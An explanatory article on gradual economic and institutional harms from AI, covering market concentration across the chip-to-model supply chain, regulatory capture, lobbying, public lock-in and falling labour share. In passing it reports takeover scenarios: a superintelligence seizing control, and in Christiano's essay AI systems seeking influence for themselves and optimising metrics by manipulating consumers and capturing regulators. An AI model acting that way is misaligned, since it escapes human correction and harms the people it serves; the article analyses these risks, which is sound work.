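# Gradual economic and institutional harms from AI: market concentration, regulatory capture, public dependence and the ranking of risks

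## What are gradual economic and institutional harms from AI?

Gradual economic and institutional harms from AI build up over years through ordinary business and politics, rather than through a single accident, attack or machine revolt. They arise from slow changes in who owns the wealth AI produces, who writes the rules for AI companies, how well governments can function without those companies, and what behaviour the companies reward in their staff. Most of these processes predate AI. Adam Smith, for example, criticised chartered monopolies in 1776. The newer claim is that AI could strengthen these processes, perhaps to a point where people can no longer reverse them.

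Market concentration and regulatory capture can reinforce each other. A firm with market power, meaning that it can charge well above its costs without losing its customers to a rival, can spend part of the extra profit on lobbying and election campaigns. If legislators then weaken or delay a rule that would have cost the firm money or let competitors in, the firm's market power grows, and it has more to spend on further lobbying and campaigns. *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) calls this loop the "Medici vicious circle", after the family that ruled Florence.

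Zingales's starkest example is the East India Company, which received a 15-year English trading monopoly in 1600. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the Company's stockholders bought enough of the competitor's shares to force a merger. The Company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million in exchange for a renewed monopoly. Through further lobbying and bribes, it kept its last monopoly, on the tea trade, until 1833.

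Modern evidence covers only part of the chain. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2025) matched two decades of US mergers with records of lobbying and campaign contributions. Lobbying by the merging firms rose by 15–35% after a merger, or $70,000 to $180,000 a year for the typical firm. The association with campaign contributions was weaker. Their explanation is that when many firms compete on price, they compete away any gain from a favourable rule, so none has much reason to pay for lobbying. Merged firms no longer undercut each other and can keep the gain. The study supports the step from concentration to political spending but doesn't establish whether the spending led to weaker rules.

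AI companies and their backers are already spending money to influence politics. Ahead of the US midterm elections of November 2026, AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Some of that went to super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) counted $50.7 million in primary spending by two super PAC networks, including $21.3 million on a single New York candidate, Alex Bores. But the two networks are rivals. OpenAI's president and investors in the company funded one, while the other, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, says it wants tighter regulation. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed also lost, as Stan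 (2026) reported two days after the vote in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. So although political spending tends to lead to regulatory capture, the process can fail at any step.

### The four processes

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales, capacity or inputs. For AI, the key input is compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train and run models. Concentration of capital is a related but separate process. It concerns who owns the machines and shares, and so who receives the income if AI does work that people used to do for wages. Even a market with dozens of competing AI firms could move income from workers to shareholders.

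Regulatory capture is the process by which regulation comes to serve the industry it covers, or another special interest, instead of the public. It can happen without bribery. Zingales stresses the unspoken promise of a later job, which an official will believe more readily if the firm looks certain to survive and dominate. Zingales also cites an estimate that US regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against banks that lobbied. This is consistent with capture, but banks that lobby may also differ from other banks in ways that matter to inspectors. Capture is hard to identify in any industry because a rule that the industry likes may also serve the public.

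Public institutions become dependent when they rely on a firm's models, cloud services or staff for work they can no longer do themselves. The danger is lock-in, which means that a customer cannot change supplier without great expense, long delays or lost function. A locked-in government regulates a company whose failure or refusal to supply it would stop the government's own services. The Treasury was in a similar position with the East India Company, because it had taken the Company's money and had something to lose from a quarrel.

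Incentive drift is a slow change in what an organisation does because rewards favour it, though nobody decides to give up the organisation's stated aims. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives an example. In early 2018 an Uber self-driving car struck and killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but Uber's engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. All of this could have happened without anyone at Uber deciding that safety no longer mattered.

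### Three outcomes that people confuse

These processes could lead to very different outcomes, and much of the disagreement about them arises because people have different outcomes in mind.

The mildest is serious but reversible harm, such as higher prices, lost wages, a bad law or a failed public service. Later voters, courts or competitors can undo the arrangement that caused it. The United States once did this over about four decades. Zingales traces the political power of big business from its height in the late 1800s through the Tillman Act of 1907, which barred corporations from giving directly to federal candidates, the antitrust law of 1914 and the break-ups of the New Deal. Harm can still be large when the arrangement behind it is later undone. The East India Company eventually lost its power, but while it ruled Bengal it monopolised the grain trade, and after drought struck in 1769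 it raised its land tax, and more than 10 million people starved.

A more serious outcome is lasting rule by a small group. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes a world in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. This could happen through a coup, but the profile also describes an economic route. Governments today have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and educated, because such citizens work better and pay more tax. That reason would disappear if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. Rulers would also need fewer helpers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and a project that large has to convince its workers that the aim is at least tolerable. A workforce of AI systems may need no convincing and could help the rulers stay in power, which is why 80,000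 Hours expects such rule to last.

In both of these endings, some humans are still in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a further possibility, in which humans in general lose influence as AI replaces the people whom economies, states and cultures needed. Owners and presidents would lose influence too. *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a sceptical reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, responds to this idea with the question, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" The question is fair, because a loss of influence can only be measured against an earlier level.

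Evidence that AI will concentrate power in a few people may not be evidence that it will disempower everyone. If the shareholders of three AI companies came to own half the world's wealth, that would be a strong sign of rule by a few but, on its face, a sign against the disempowerment of everyone, since the shareholders are human and would have more influence than before. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, makes this argument. It guesses that all humans losing power even though AI systems do what people intend is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from AI systems that pursue unintended aims. That number is one person's judgement after a couple of days' reading, but the distinction between the outcomes is sound.

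### Decisive and accumulative risk

Existential risks, the gravest kind, are risks of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Writers on AI have mostly pictured such a catastrophe as sudden. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Under this hypothesis, one large, abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, kills humanity or permanently cripples it. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

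Under the decisive hypothesis, the harm comes from a single superintelligence that reaches nearly every system at once and grows stronger with each resource it takes. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many different AI systems each damage the few sectors they touch. The damage spreads through particular connections between sectors, and a society that could have absorbed any one harm gradually loses its ability to correct itself. Kasirzadeh compares this with greenhouse gas emissions, which are trivial individually but not in total. In the paper's example, set in 2040, a cyberattack hits power grids in a world that manipulation, surveillance and mass unemployment have already weakened.

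Toby Ord, a philosopher and influential writer on existential risk, built the decisive view into his definition of existential catastrophe. In a 2020 passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", which excludes a series of lesser events whose total effect is bad, and adds that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Read strictly, the definition limits what counts as a catastrophe, but not how long its causes can take to build up. Someone can accept it and still think that decades of erosion made the final event possible; Kasirzadeh notes that Ord elsewhere describes climate change as a gradual and continuous process. The definition does exclude a slow loss of influence that doesn't end in such an event, unless an unnoticed point of no return counts as one.

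Accumulative risk, as Kasirzadeh describes it, differs from gradual disempowerment because it ends in a collapse that everyone would notice. Gradual disempowerment could be complete while the electricity stayed on and shops remained fully stocked.

### Two essays from early 2019

Earlier versions of both ideas appeared in two short pieces published five weeks apart, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. Both pieces argued from examples and had no data on an AI industry like today's.

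In an article published on 11 February 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe, then both affiliated with the Center for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed a third category of AI risk. Analysts at the time sorted AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, where somebody uses it for a bad end. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories cover only the last link in the causal chain. They added structure, because a technology can change people's situation so that even careful, well-meaning people do dangerous things. Their historical parallel was the European railway network of 1914. On one disputed reading of the First World War, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, although the trains worked perfectly and nobody misused them.

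They also proposed a rough test. If a danger would stay about the same had one person, such as a careless engineer or a malicious user, behaved differently, its cause is structural. As with an avalanche, it is then more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. Most of their examples were military, but they also counted monopolistic markets and the displacement of workers as structural harms. The categories overlap. The Uber crash, for example, looked like an accident but was caused largely by career and competitive pressures.

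In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, but badly for the underlying goals those measures stand for. A police force can cut reported crime without preventing crime, and an investor can grow richer on paper without controlling more resources. Christiano argued that machine learning widens the gap between measured and underlying goals, because it can search an enormous number of strategies for whatever raises the measured number. Companies that optimise profit would drift towards manipulating consumers and capturing regulators, and laws would come to only look effective. For a while people would notice and patch the measures, but the patching would grow too complex for human reasoning, and they would hand it to systems that also pursue measurable goals. Christiano called this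 result "going out with a whimper". The second half of the post describes a rapid breakdown caused by AI systems that seek influence for themselves.

The slow first half of *What failure looks like* assumes that researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people actually want, an assumption the market-power chain doesn't need. In the comments, Christiano called this half misleading about speed, since the whole phase might look brief to an onlooker. Carl Shulman replied that he doubted the phase would be stable at all. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and reverse the damage, and that people who had lost that ability would soon lose nearly everything.

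### Why such processes are hard to see

Each step benefits someone, often a reputable person or organization. An agency that buys a good AI service answers its mail faster. A merger may lower costs. Christiano expected people to actually get richer for a while as they gradually lost control. If so, the figures that governments watch most closely, such as growth and share prices, would improve even as the harm grew.

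Blame is just as hard to assign. The Uber engineers answered to a chief executive, who faced poor market prospects that no one person had created. Courts and newspapers are good at finding culprits, but when there isn't one, they tend to blame the last person who was at the controls.

Gradual harms may also have no clear moment of failure. Investigators can say exactly when a power cut or a coup happened, but not when a ministry lost the ability to run its own systems. Christiano thought there might never be a discrete point at which people agreed that things had gone wrong.

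Lobbying expenditure is a limited guide to a company's political influence. In 2014 Google took in $80 billion and spent $16 million on lobbying, or 0.02% of its revenue. Zingales interprets this as a sign that a firm everyone already wants to please has little need to pay, so researchers should look at what companies obtain rather than what they spend. But an outcome that suits a company can have many causes. Arguments about gradual harm share this weakness, because an absence of visible damage is equally consistent with slow harm and with no harm. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track or predict accumulating damage and proposes monitoring critical thresholds, but concedes that the early warning signals are still an open question.

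Gradual harms also give people time to react. According to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, people will understand these problems far better once they begin to unfold, and will have powerful AI to help them respond. The 2026 campaign modestly supports this view. As voters grew angrier about data centres and threats to jobs, the AI super PACs pulled back, and Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. But the size of data centres helped voters notice them, and the terms of a government software contract, or the reasons for a promotion inside an AI company, are much easier to miss.

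## How concentrated is the AI industry, and where does market power lie?

Market concentration is the easiest of the four processes to quantify, but published figures for AI differ enormously, mainly because AI depends on a chain of separate markets. A dozen companies compete in some of these markets, and at least one has a single seller.

The AI supply chain starts with minerals such as copper and gallium. Toolmakers build the machines for chip factories, including the scanners that print the finest circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. The factories make processors, and advanced packaging then joins the processors to stacks of very fast memory. This produces accelerators, chips specialised for AI, most of which are Nvidia's. Cloud companies install them in data centres and rent out the capacity. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use it to train and run models, and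 other companies build applications, such as coding assistants, on the models. Economists call the mineral end upstream and the application end downstream.

### The layers on one scale

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If five firms have shares of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, the index is 900 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 100 = 2,250. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred firms with 1% each score 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 4.4.

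Under US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and a merger is presumed harmful if it leaves the market above that level and raises the index by more than 100 points. If the two smallest firms in the example merged, their 225 and 100 points would become 625, and the index would rise by 300 to 2,550, so the presumption would apply. The presumption covers only mergers, so a market can stay above 1,800 for decades without anyone breaking the law.

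Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, rated most layers of the chain on this scale, using figures as of July 2026. Concentration is modest downstream and extreme upstream.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest of three firms) | 4,174 |
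| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC, of Taiwan) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML, of the Netherlands) | about 10,000 |

The figure for models is the weakest because it comes from one day's usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Its users probably switch more readily than typical customers, and the data exclude ChatGPT subscriptions and contracts that businesses sign directly with a model developer. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, made up about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, which suggests that its customers are unusually sensitive to price. The true index for the whole market could be well above 1,150. Akimitsu also gives a lower figure, about 490 for 2025, but this is based on the number of frontier models each organisation released, so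 a model that nobody used counts as much as a popular one.

The table also has no row for accelerators, because Akimitsu had only the leader's share, 86%. That share alone puts the minimum Herfindahl-Hirschman index at almost 7,400 (86 squared), since other firms' shares can only add to it. Accelerators therefore belong with packaging and lithography rather than with cloud and models.

The gallium figure is the share of a country, while the others are shares of companies. Several Chinese producers might compete with each other, but they all need the same government's permission to export. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. The model layer also looks different by country. Measured by where developers are based, its index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026 (based on part of the year), because the United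 States and China produce nearly all frontier models.

The kind of damage a concentrated layer can do depends on its share of the final cost. If an input makes up a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises that cost by about θ%. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so a seller who doubled its price would barely affect AI companies, but one who stopped selling could halt production. Hardware, by contrast, dominates the lifetime cost of an AI data centre, so whoever sets the price of accelerators affects the price of everything downstream.

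Akimitsu concludes that competition law cannot reach the most concentrated layers because they are abroad or controlled by states. This is right for gallium and ASML, but Nvidia is an American company, and the US Justice Department is already investigating it. The foreign monopolies also don't simply reflect where resources are found. China has 32% of the world's graphite reserves but does 93% of the processing, and Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making gallium when cheaper Chinese metal arrived. Other countries could rebuild such capacity, though it would take years.

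### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Cloud revenue is only a proxy for control of AI hardware. The research group Epoch AI tracks the chips themselves and estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All but Meta are large sellers of cloud services. The 71% figure is approximate because the estimate covers chips from five manufacturers, misses some owners and compares chips only by their peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100.

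OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use, so ownership of compute doesn't show who uses it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used perhaps 20–30%, and the AI labs inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15%. So the five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the total. The rest went to smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and uses such as selecting posts and advertisements for social media feeds. The author calls these estimates more tentative than Epoch's usual data. The figures for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because both companies divide their chips among several businesses.

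The trend is clearer, and it is toward concentration. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled, and Anthropic's probably grew faster than OpenAI's. If two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and the world may not produce enough chips for it to come true. But it shows how a market that looks open today could become highly concentrated within a few years without any mergers.

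### How concentration builds up

The simplest cause of concentration is that developing a model costs far more than using it to answer one more query. Suppose a hypothetical model costs $1 billion to develop and 0.1 cents per query to run. A developer that answers 100 billion queries has to earn 1.1 cents on each to break even, while one that answers a trillion needs only 0.2 cents. The larger developer can therefore make a profit at prices that would cause the smaller one to lose money. This advantage weakens as running costs grow, which is happening because AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, process far more text per task than chatbots do. But running models at scale requires data centres, which have large fixed costs of their own. The five largest US technology companies made $400 billion of capital investments in 2025 and are forecast to make $660 billion in 2026.

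A developer with many users also collects more examples of where its model fails, which it can use to improve the next one. Its customers learn too, which can make them less likely to switch. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a company that builds an application on one developer's model and can later switch to a newcomer's. While running the application, the company learns how to adapt the first model cheaply, but much of that knowledge is useless with another. If this learning is weak, the developer does best to charge a high fee, publish everything about its model and let the customer leave. If it is stronger, the developer keeps the fee high but withholds information that would make a rival's model easier to adopt. If it is very strong, the developer cuts its fee, because a customer who uses the model heavily now will stay and pay later. The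 result is purely theoretical, but it suggests that low prices may not be a sign of competition, since a developer can use them to lock customers in. The same lock-in can affect government agencies that build on a single model.

A company that controls an input can also use it against competitors. Economists call this foreclosure. It tempts firms with vertical integration, meaning that they control several successive stages of production, because they sell an input to the same companies they compete with further down the chain. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when it would pay a company that sells access to its model and also has its own application. The company doesn't have to refuse anyone or raise its price. It can give rival applications slower answers, lower usage limits or fewer features, all of which are hard for outsiders to detect. In the model, the supplier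 serves its own application better than its rivals' when

α · m · s · (1 − s + r) > p · ρ · η / q

The left side is what the supplier gains in the application market. Here α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the underlying model, m and s are the profit margin and market share of the supplier's own application, and r is each rival's market share. The right side is the access revenue the supplier loses when worse service drives rivals away. Rivals pay p for access and get service of quality q. Each is in the market with probability ρ, which falls by η percent when service gets 1% worse.

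Invented numbers show how the result depends on how easily rivals can leave. With α = 0.5, m = 1.4, s = 0.3 and r = 0.1, the left side is 0.168. With p = 0.2 and both ρ and q at 0.8, the right side is 0.2 × η. If rivals have few alternatives and η is 0.5, the supplier would lose only 0.1, so it favours its own application. If they can leave easily and η is 1, it would lose 0.2, so unequal service is unprofitable. Part of the gap in quality would come from the supplier improving its own product rather than making anyone else's worse, so the gap alone doesn't prove harm.

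In Besanson's model, η includes customers who move to another supplier, so competition between AI developers is the main restraint on foreclosure. The model assumes a single dominant supplier, but business customers had three major ones in April 2026. Its ratings of individual companies also rest partly on judgement. It fits best where an application depends heavily on one AI model. Anthropic, for example, sells model access to coding companies and competes with them through Claude Code. Cursor, one of these companies, has some protection because it uses models from several developers.

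That protection fails if the best models are not for sale. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone, but it gave only selected partners access to a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Besanson argues that an advantage from restricted access lasts longer, because competition among the ordinary models does not erode it. A developer may have good safety reasons to restrict a model and still profit from the restriction, so outsiders will find it hard to tell a safety precaution from an attempt to shut out competitors.

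Chip makers, cloud companies and developers also own parts of each other or depend on each other's business. Nvidia has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and both use its chips, though Anthropic also relies heavily on chips designed by Amazon and Google. Google rents chips to Anthropic and also develops competing models. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year. The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to win because every developer needs more and more of their cloud services. That is plausible, but these deals also create competition, since Anthropic could hardly have challenged OpenAI if it had needed to build its own data centres first. The main concern is whether a supplier can decide which developers grow,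 for instance by allocating scarce chips to those it has invested in.

Finally, a crash could concentrate the industry quickly. US railway construction had three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and annual spending peaked at nearly 5% of GDP in the early 1870s, according to Fortune (2026). Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching 3% of US GDP. Developers that have promised to pay for years of compute could fail if they ran out of revenue or funding, and companies with cash could then buy their staff, models and data centres cheaply. Wheeler (2026, *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*) warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals this way unless regulators act first.

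The largest technology companies have paid for much of the boom from their profits, which long reassured investors. Those profits would also make them the natural buyers of rivals after a bust. But their investment now takes up most of their operating profits, so a crash might leave them with less to spend on rivals than the railway comparison implies. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models could survive a bust as a base for later innovation, but that the benefits would probably not spread as widely as they did after earlier infrastructure booms.

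### Evidence that models still compete

In 2026 the model market had no stable leader, many newcomers and falling prices, which suggests that these forces were not yet decisive. The best evidence is in *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of available models rose from 22 to 453. Over the same period, the price of using a model of given quality fell by nearly 80%.

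The brief also tracks an "economic frontier" of models that perform best at their price and that no cheaper model matches. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on the frontier rose from two to eight, including large technology companies and specialised newcomers from the United States and China. Models typically stayed on it for only a few months. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that an early lead reinforces itself through data and scale.

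Open-weight models also put pressure on prices, because customers can instead download a free model, run it on any cloud and adapt it as they like. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, has counted more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to Xu and colleagues. Epoch AI reports that demand for open-weight models may be growing quickly and that their quality isn't far behind that of the leading models.

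This is a strong case against any claim that one or two companies already control AI models, but it is weaker as a forecast. A developer can reach the economic frontier with a cheap, modest model that hardly anyone buys. The OECD concedes that data on market shares are hard to get, but still describes the market as highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few large sellers dominate it. Some of the fall in prices may also reflect companies accepting losses to win customers, as Xu and colleagues would expect where learning is strong.

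The supply of open-weight models depends on companies' willingness to release them. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but not those of Muse Spark, which it released in 2026. OpenAI moved partly in the other direction in 2025, when it released open-weight models alongside its closed ones. Anyone who runs an open-weight model still needs compute. Free models therefore weaken the market power of other developers, but not that of the companies that make or own the chips, and may bring those companies more customers.

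### When models compete but their inputs do not

Even when AI developers compete hard, users can still overpay if only a few companies supply compute. Suppose a task needs compute that would cost $1 in a competitive market, but the few companies able to supply it charge $1.50. Competing developers would sell the task for little more than $1.50, and users would still bear the suppliers' 50-cent markup. A study of the model market alone would miss this markup, because developers' margins would look thin, newcomers would keep arriving and the lead would change hands every few months.

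The hourly price of renting an accelerator rose by about 30% in early 2026, as demand from OpenAI and Anthropic grew. The increase could reflect scarcity rather than market power, and high prices encourage suppliers to build more. Model prices can fall even as rental prices rise, because better chips and software get more work out of each hour. But the increase shows that a boom in a competitive model market can raise the income of hardware owners.

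Nvidia has competitors. Google and Amazon design accelerators, and Anthropic uses both companies' chips as well as Nvidia's. AMD sells accelerators to several AI labs and cloud companies. Nvidia's largest customers are rich enough to pay for alternatives, which makes its 86% share less secure than it would be if Nvidia sold to thousands of small buyers. There are no alternatives to ASML's most advanced scanners and very few to TSMC's packaging.

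Vertical integration can help users, so not every integrated company is a threat. If a chip monopolist and a cloud monopolist each add a profit margin, the final price is higher than if one company owned both and added a single margin. Xu and colleagues find a similar benefit when a developer merges with a company that builds on its model, provided that learning from use is strong. When that learning is weak, the merger can do harm, because it ties the application to one model even if a rival's would be cheaper to adapt.

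On present evidence, Nvidia and the companies its chips depend on have the most secure market power in AI. Owners of large data centres have considerable power while compute is scarce, and model developers' power appears the least durable. Google deserves particular attention because it owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, rents part of it out and competes with some of the companies that rent it. Competition between models will probably last as long as new developers can rent large amounts of compute on terms similar to those suppliers give their own labs. If that stops being true, the number of developers on the economic frontier could fall quickly from eight to two or three.

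If companies use the profits from market power to lobby, as in the Medici vicious circle, chip makers and cloud providers are likely to seek political influence because they are among the companies with the most to protect, though debates about AI regulation usually centre on chatbot developers.

### The inquiry into Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia's pending purchase of Hugging Face tests how regulators handle market power that extends from one layer of the AI industry to another. Nvidia announced the deal, worth about $12.9 billion, on 3 September 2026. Hugging Face hosts over 3 million open models and 500,000 datasets and has more than 18 million developers as users, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). The two companies sell different things, so the merger would hardly change the HHI of either market, and the presumption based on an HHI above 1,800 offers little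 help. The concern is foreclosure, in which a merged company restricts its rivals' access to customers or to products they need.

The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*). Nvidia could, for example, make models that run best on its own chips easier to find than those that suit AMD's or Google's. Besanson's model suggests that Nvidia's incentive to do this depends on how much it would gain in chip sales and how easily developers could move to another site. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open and to let it work with other companies' chips and clouds. That promise would be hard to police because a small change in a search ranking leaves little trace.

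The questions are part of a wider investigation into Nvidia that began under President Biden. According to 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, officials are looking at whether the company offered customers larger allocations of scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip start-up. They are also examining whether Nvidia arranged its $20 billion deal with Groq to avoid a merger review. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives instead of buying the company. If such deals escape review, merger law won't cover some of the most important changes in the industry. France has its own antitrust investigation of Nvidia. An investigation isn't evidence of wrongdoing, and the American one may never lead to a lawsuit.

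AI companies have also asked for a US antitrust exemption so that they can agree on limits to AI development. The head of the Federal Trade Commission viewed the request with suspicion, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

By 29 October the Justice Department had not announced a challenge to Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face or a "second request", the demand for documents that opens an in-depth merger review. As of 4 December the deal still needed regulatory clearance, and the companies expected to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*.

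## Will AI shift income and ownership from workers to owners of capital?

Antitrust law can stop one company from dominating a market, but it does little to determine how a competitive economy divides its income between workers and owners of capital. Economists measure that division with the labour share, the part of national income that workers receive as pay and benefits. The rest goes to owners as profits, interest and rent.

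In the United States the labour share stayed a little above 60% for decades after the Second World War, while companies automated farms, factories and telephone exchanges. Wages therefore grew about as fast as the economy, so workers gained from new technology without the government having to redistribute the proceeds. When the labour share falls, wages grow more slowly than the economy. If output doubles while the share falls from 60% to 30%, workers as a group receive no more than before.

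### When more capital helps workers

Economists often describe production with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [a · K^((s−1)/s) + (1 − a) · L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of capital. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how readily companies swap workers for machines. If s is 2 and wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, companies use about 20% more machines per worker. When companies pay for each input what one more unit of it would add to output, the two kinds of income have this ratio:

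capital income ÷ labour income = (a / (1 − a)) · (K/L)^((s−1)/s)

Suppose the labour share starts at 60%, so that the ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, and capital per worker then rises fourfold. If s is 0.5, the exponent is −1, the ratio falls to a quarter of its old value, and the labour share rises to about 86%. If s is 1, the exponent is zero and the share stays at 60%. If s is 2, the exponent is 0.5, the ratio doubles to 1.33, and the share falls to about 43%. The same function gives the change in output and pay:

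| Elasticity (s) | Labour share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | +43% | +104% |
| 1 | 60% | +74% | +74% |
| 2 | 43% | +96% | +40% |

Wages rise in every row, so workers can earn more even as the labour share falls. But when s is 2, output per worker almost doubles and workers get much less than half of the gain.

Most evidence puts s, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, below 1. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. This is why many economists rejected the thesis of Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), that without strong redistribution the fortunes of the rich keep outgrowing everyone else's incomes. Extra capital, such as more hammers, is of little use without more workers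 to use it, so as the rich accumulate capital, the income from each unit falls and workers become more valuable.

Trammell, an economist, and Patel, a podcaster, think AI will eventually remove this correction. In the function above, an economy without workers produces something only if s is greater than 1. AI and robots would make production without workers possible if they could run a whole chain of production, including building and repairing more AI and robots. Extra machines would then stay useful however few people there were to operate them. An AI assistant that lets an accountant serve twice as many clients isn't enough, because it still needs the accountant.

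### How wages could rise and then collapse

The table describes an economy that gains capital but no new kinds of machine. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model what happens when machines also learn to do more tasks, up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do every task that people can. They break all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by the compute a machine would need. People can do every task, while machines can do only those below a threshold that rises as technology improves. The tasks complement each other, as cooking and washing-up do in a restaurant, so a shortage of one limits total output.

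Call the fraction of tasks that machines can do Φ, and count capital in units that each do as much of such a task as one worker. A worker earns more than a unit of capital as long as

K/L > Φ / (1 − Φ)

With ten units of capital per worker, this holds until machines can do 10/11 of all tasks, or 91%. In one of the paper's illustrations, which assumes strong complementarity, the wage rises to nearly seven times its starting level when machines can do 83% of tasks, then falls back to its starting level at 91%. By then output is eleven times its original level, but workers receive one eleventh of it.

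When machines take over a task, output rises, and the tasks that still need people become more valuable. But displaced workers crowd into those tasks, which lowers what each worker adds. Wages rise at first because the gain in value outweighs the crowding, then fall once the crowding outweighs the gain. Beyond the threshold, an extra worker does something a machine could do and earns what the machine would earn. Rising wages in the first years of automation are therefore poor evidence that wages will keep rising.

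More capital delays the fall in wages. With 50 units per worker, the threshold rises from 91% to 98%. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation, and they simulate four versions of it. In the first, companies automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, some tasks can never be automated, and wages rise indefinitely. In the second and third, machines can do every task within 20 years and within five years, respectively. Output in both grows roughly ten times faster than usual, but wages collapse before automation is complete. In the five-year version, the collapse starts in year 3, according to Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). In the fourth, a burst of automation cuts wages at first, but they recover once capital has caught up.

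Korinek and Suh took the 20-year and five-year timelines from a guess that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023, so the scenarios illustrate a mechanism and don't predict its timing. The model's results also depend on other assumptions. If AI also speeds up invention, all incomes rise, including wages. If production is limited by something in fixed supply, such as a mineral, wages do worse. In one extension of the model, a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns ever more while automation devalues most people's work.

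### From income to wealth

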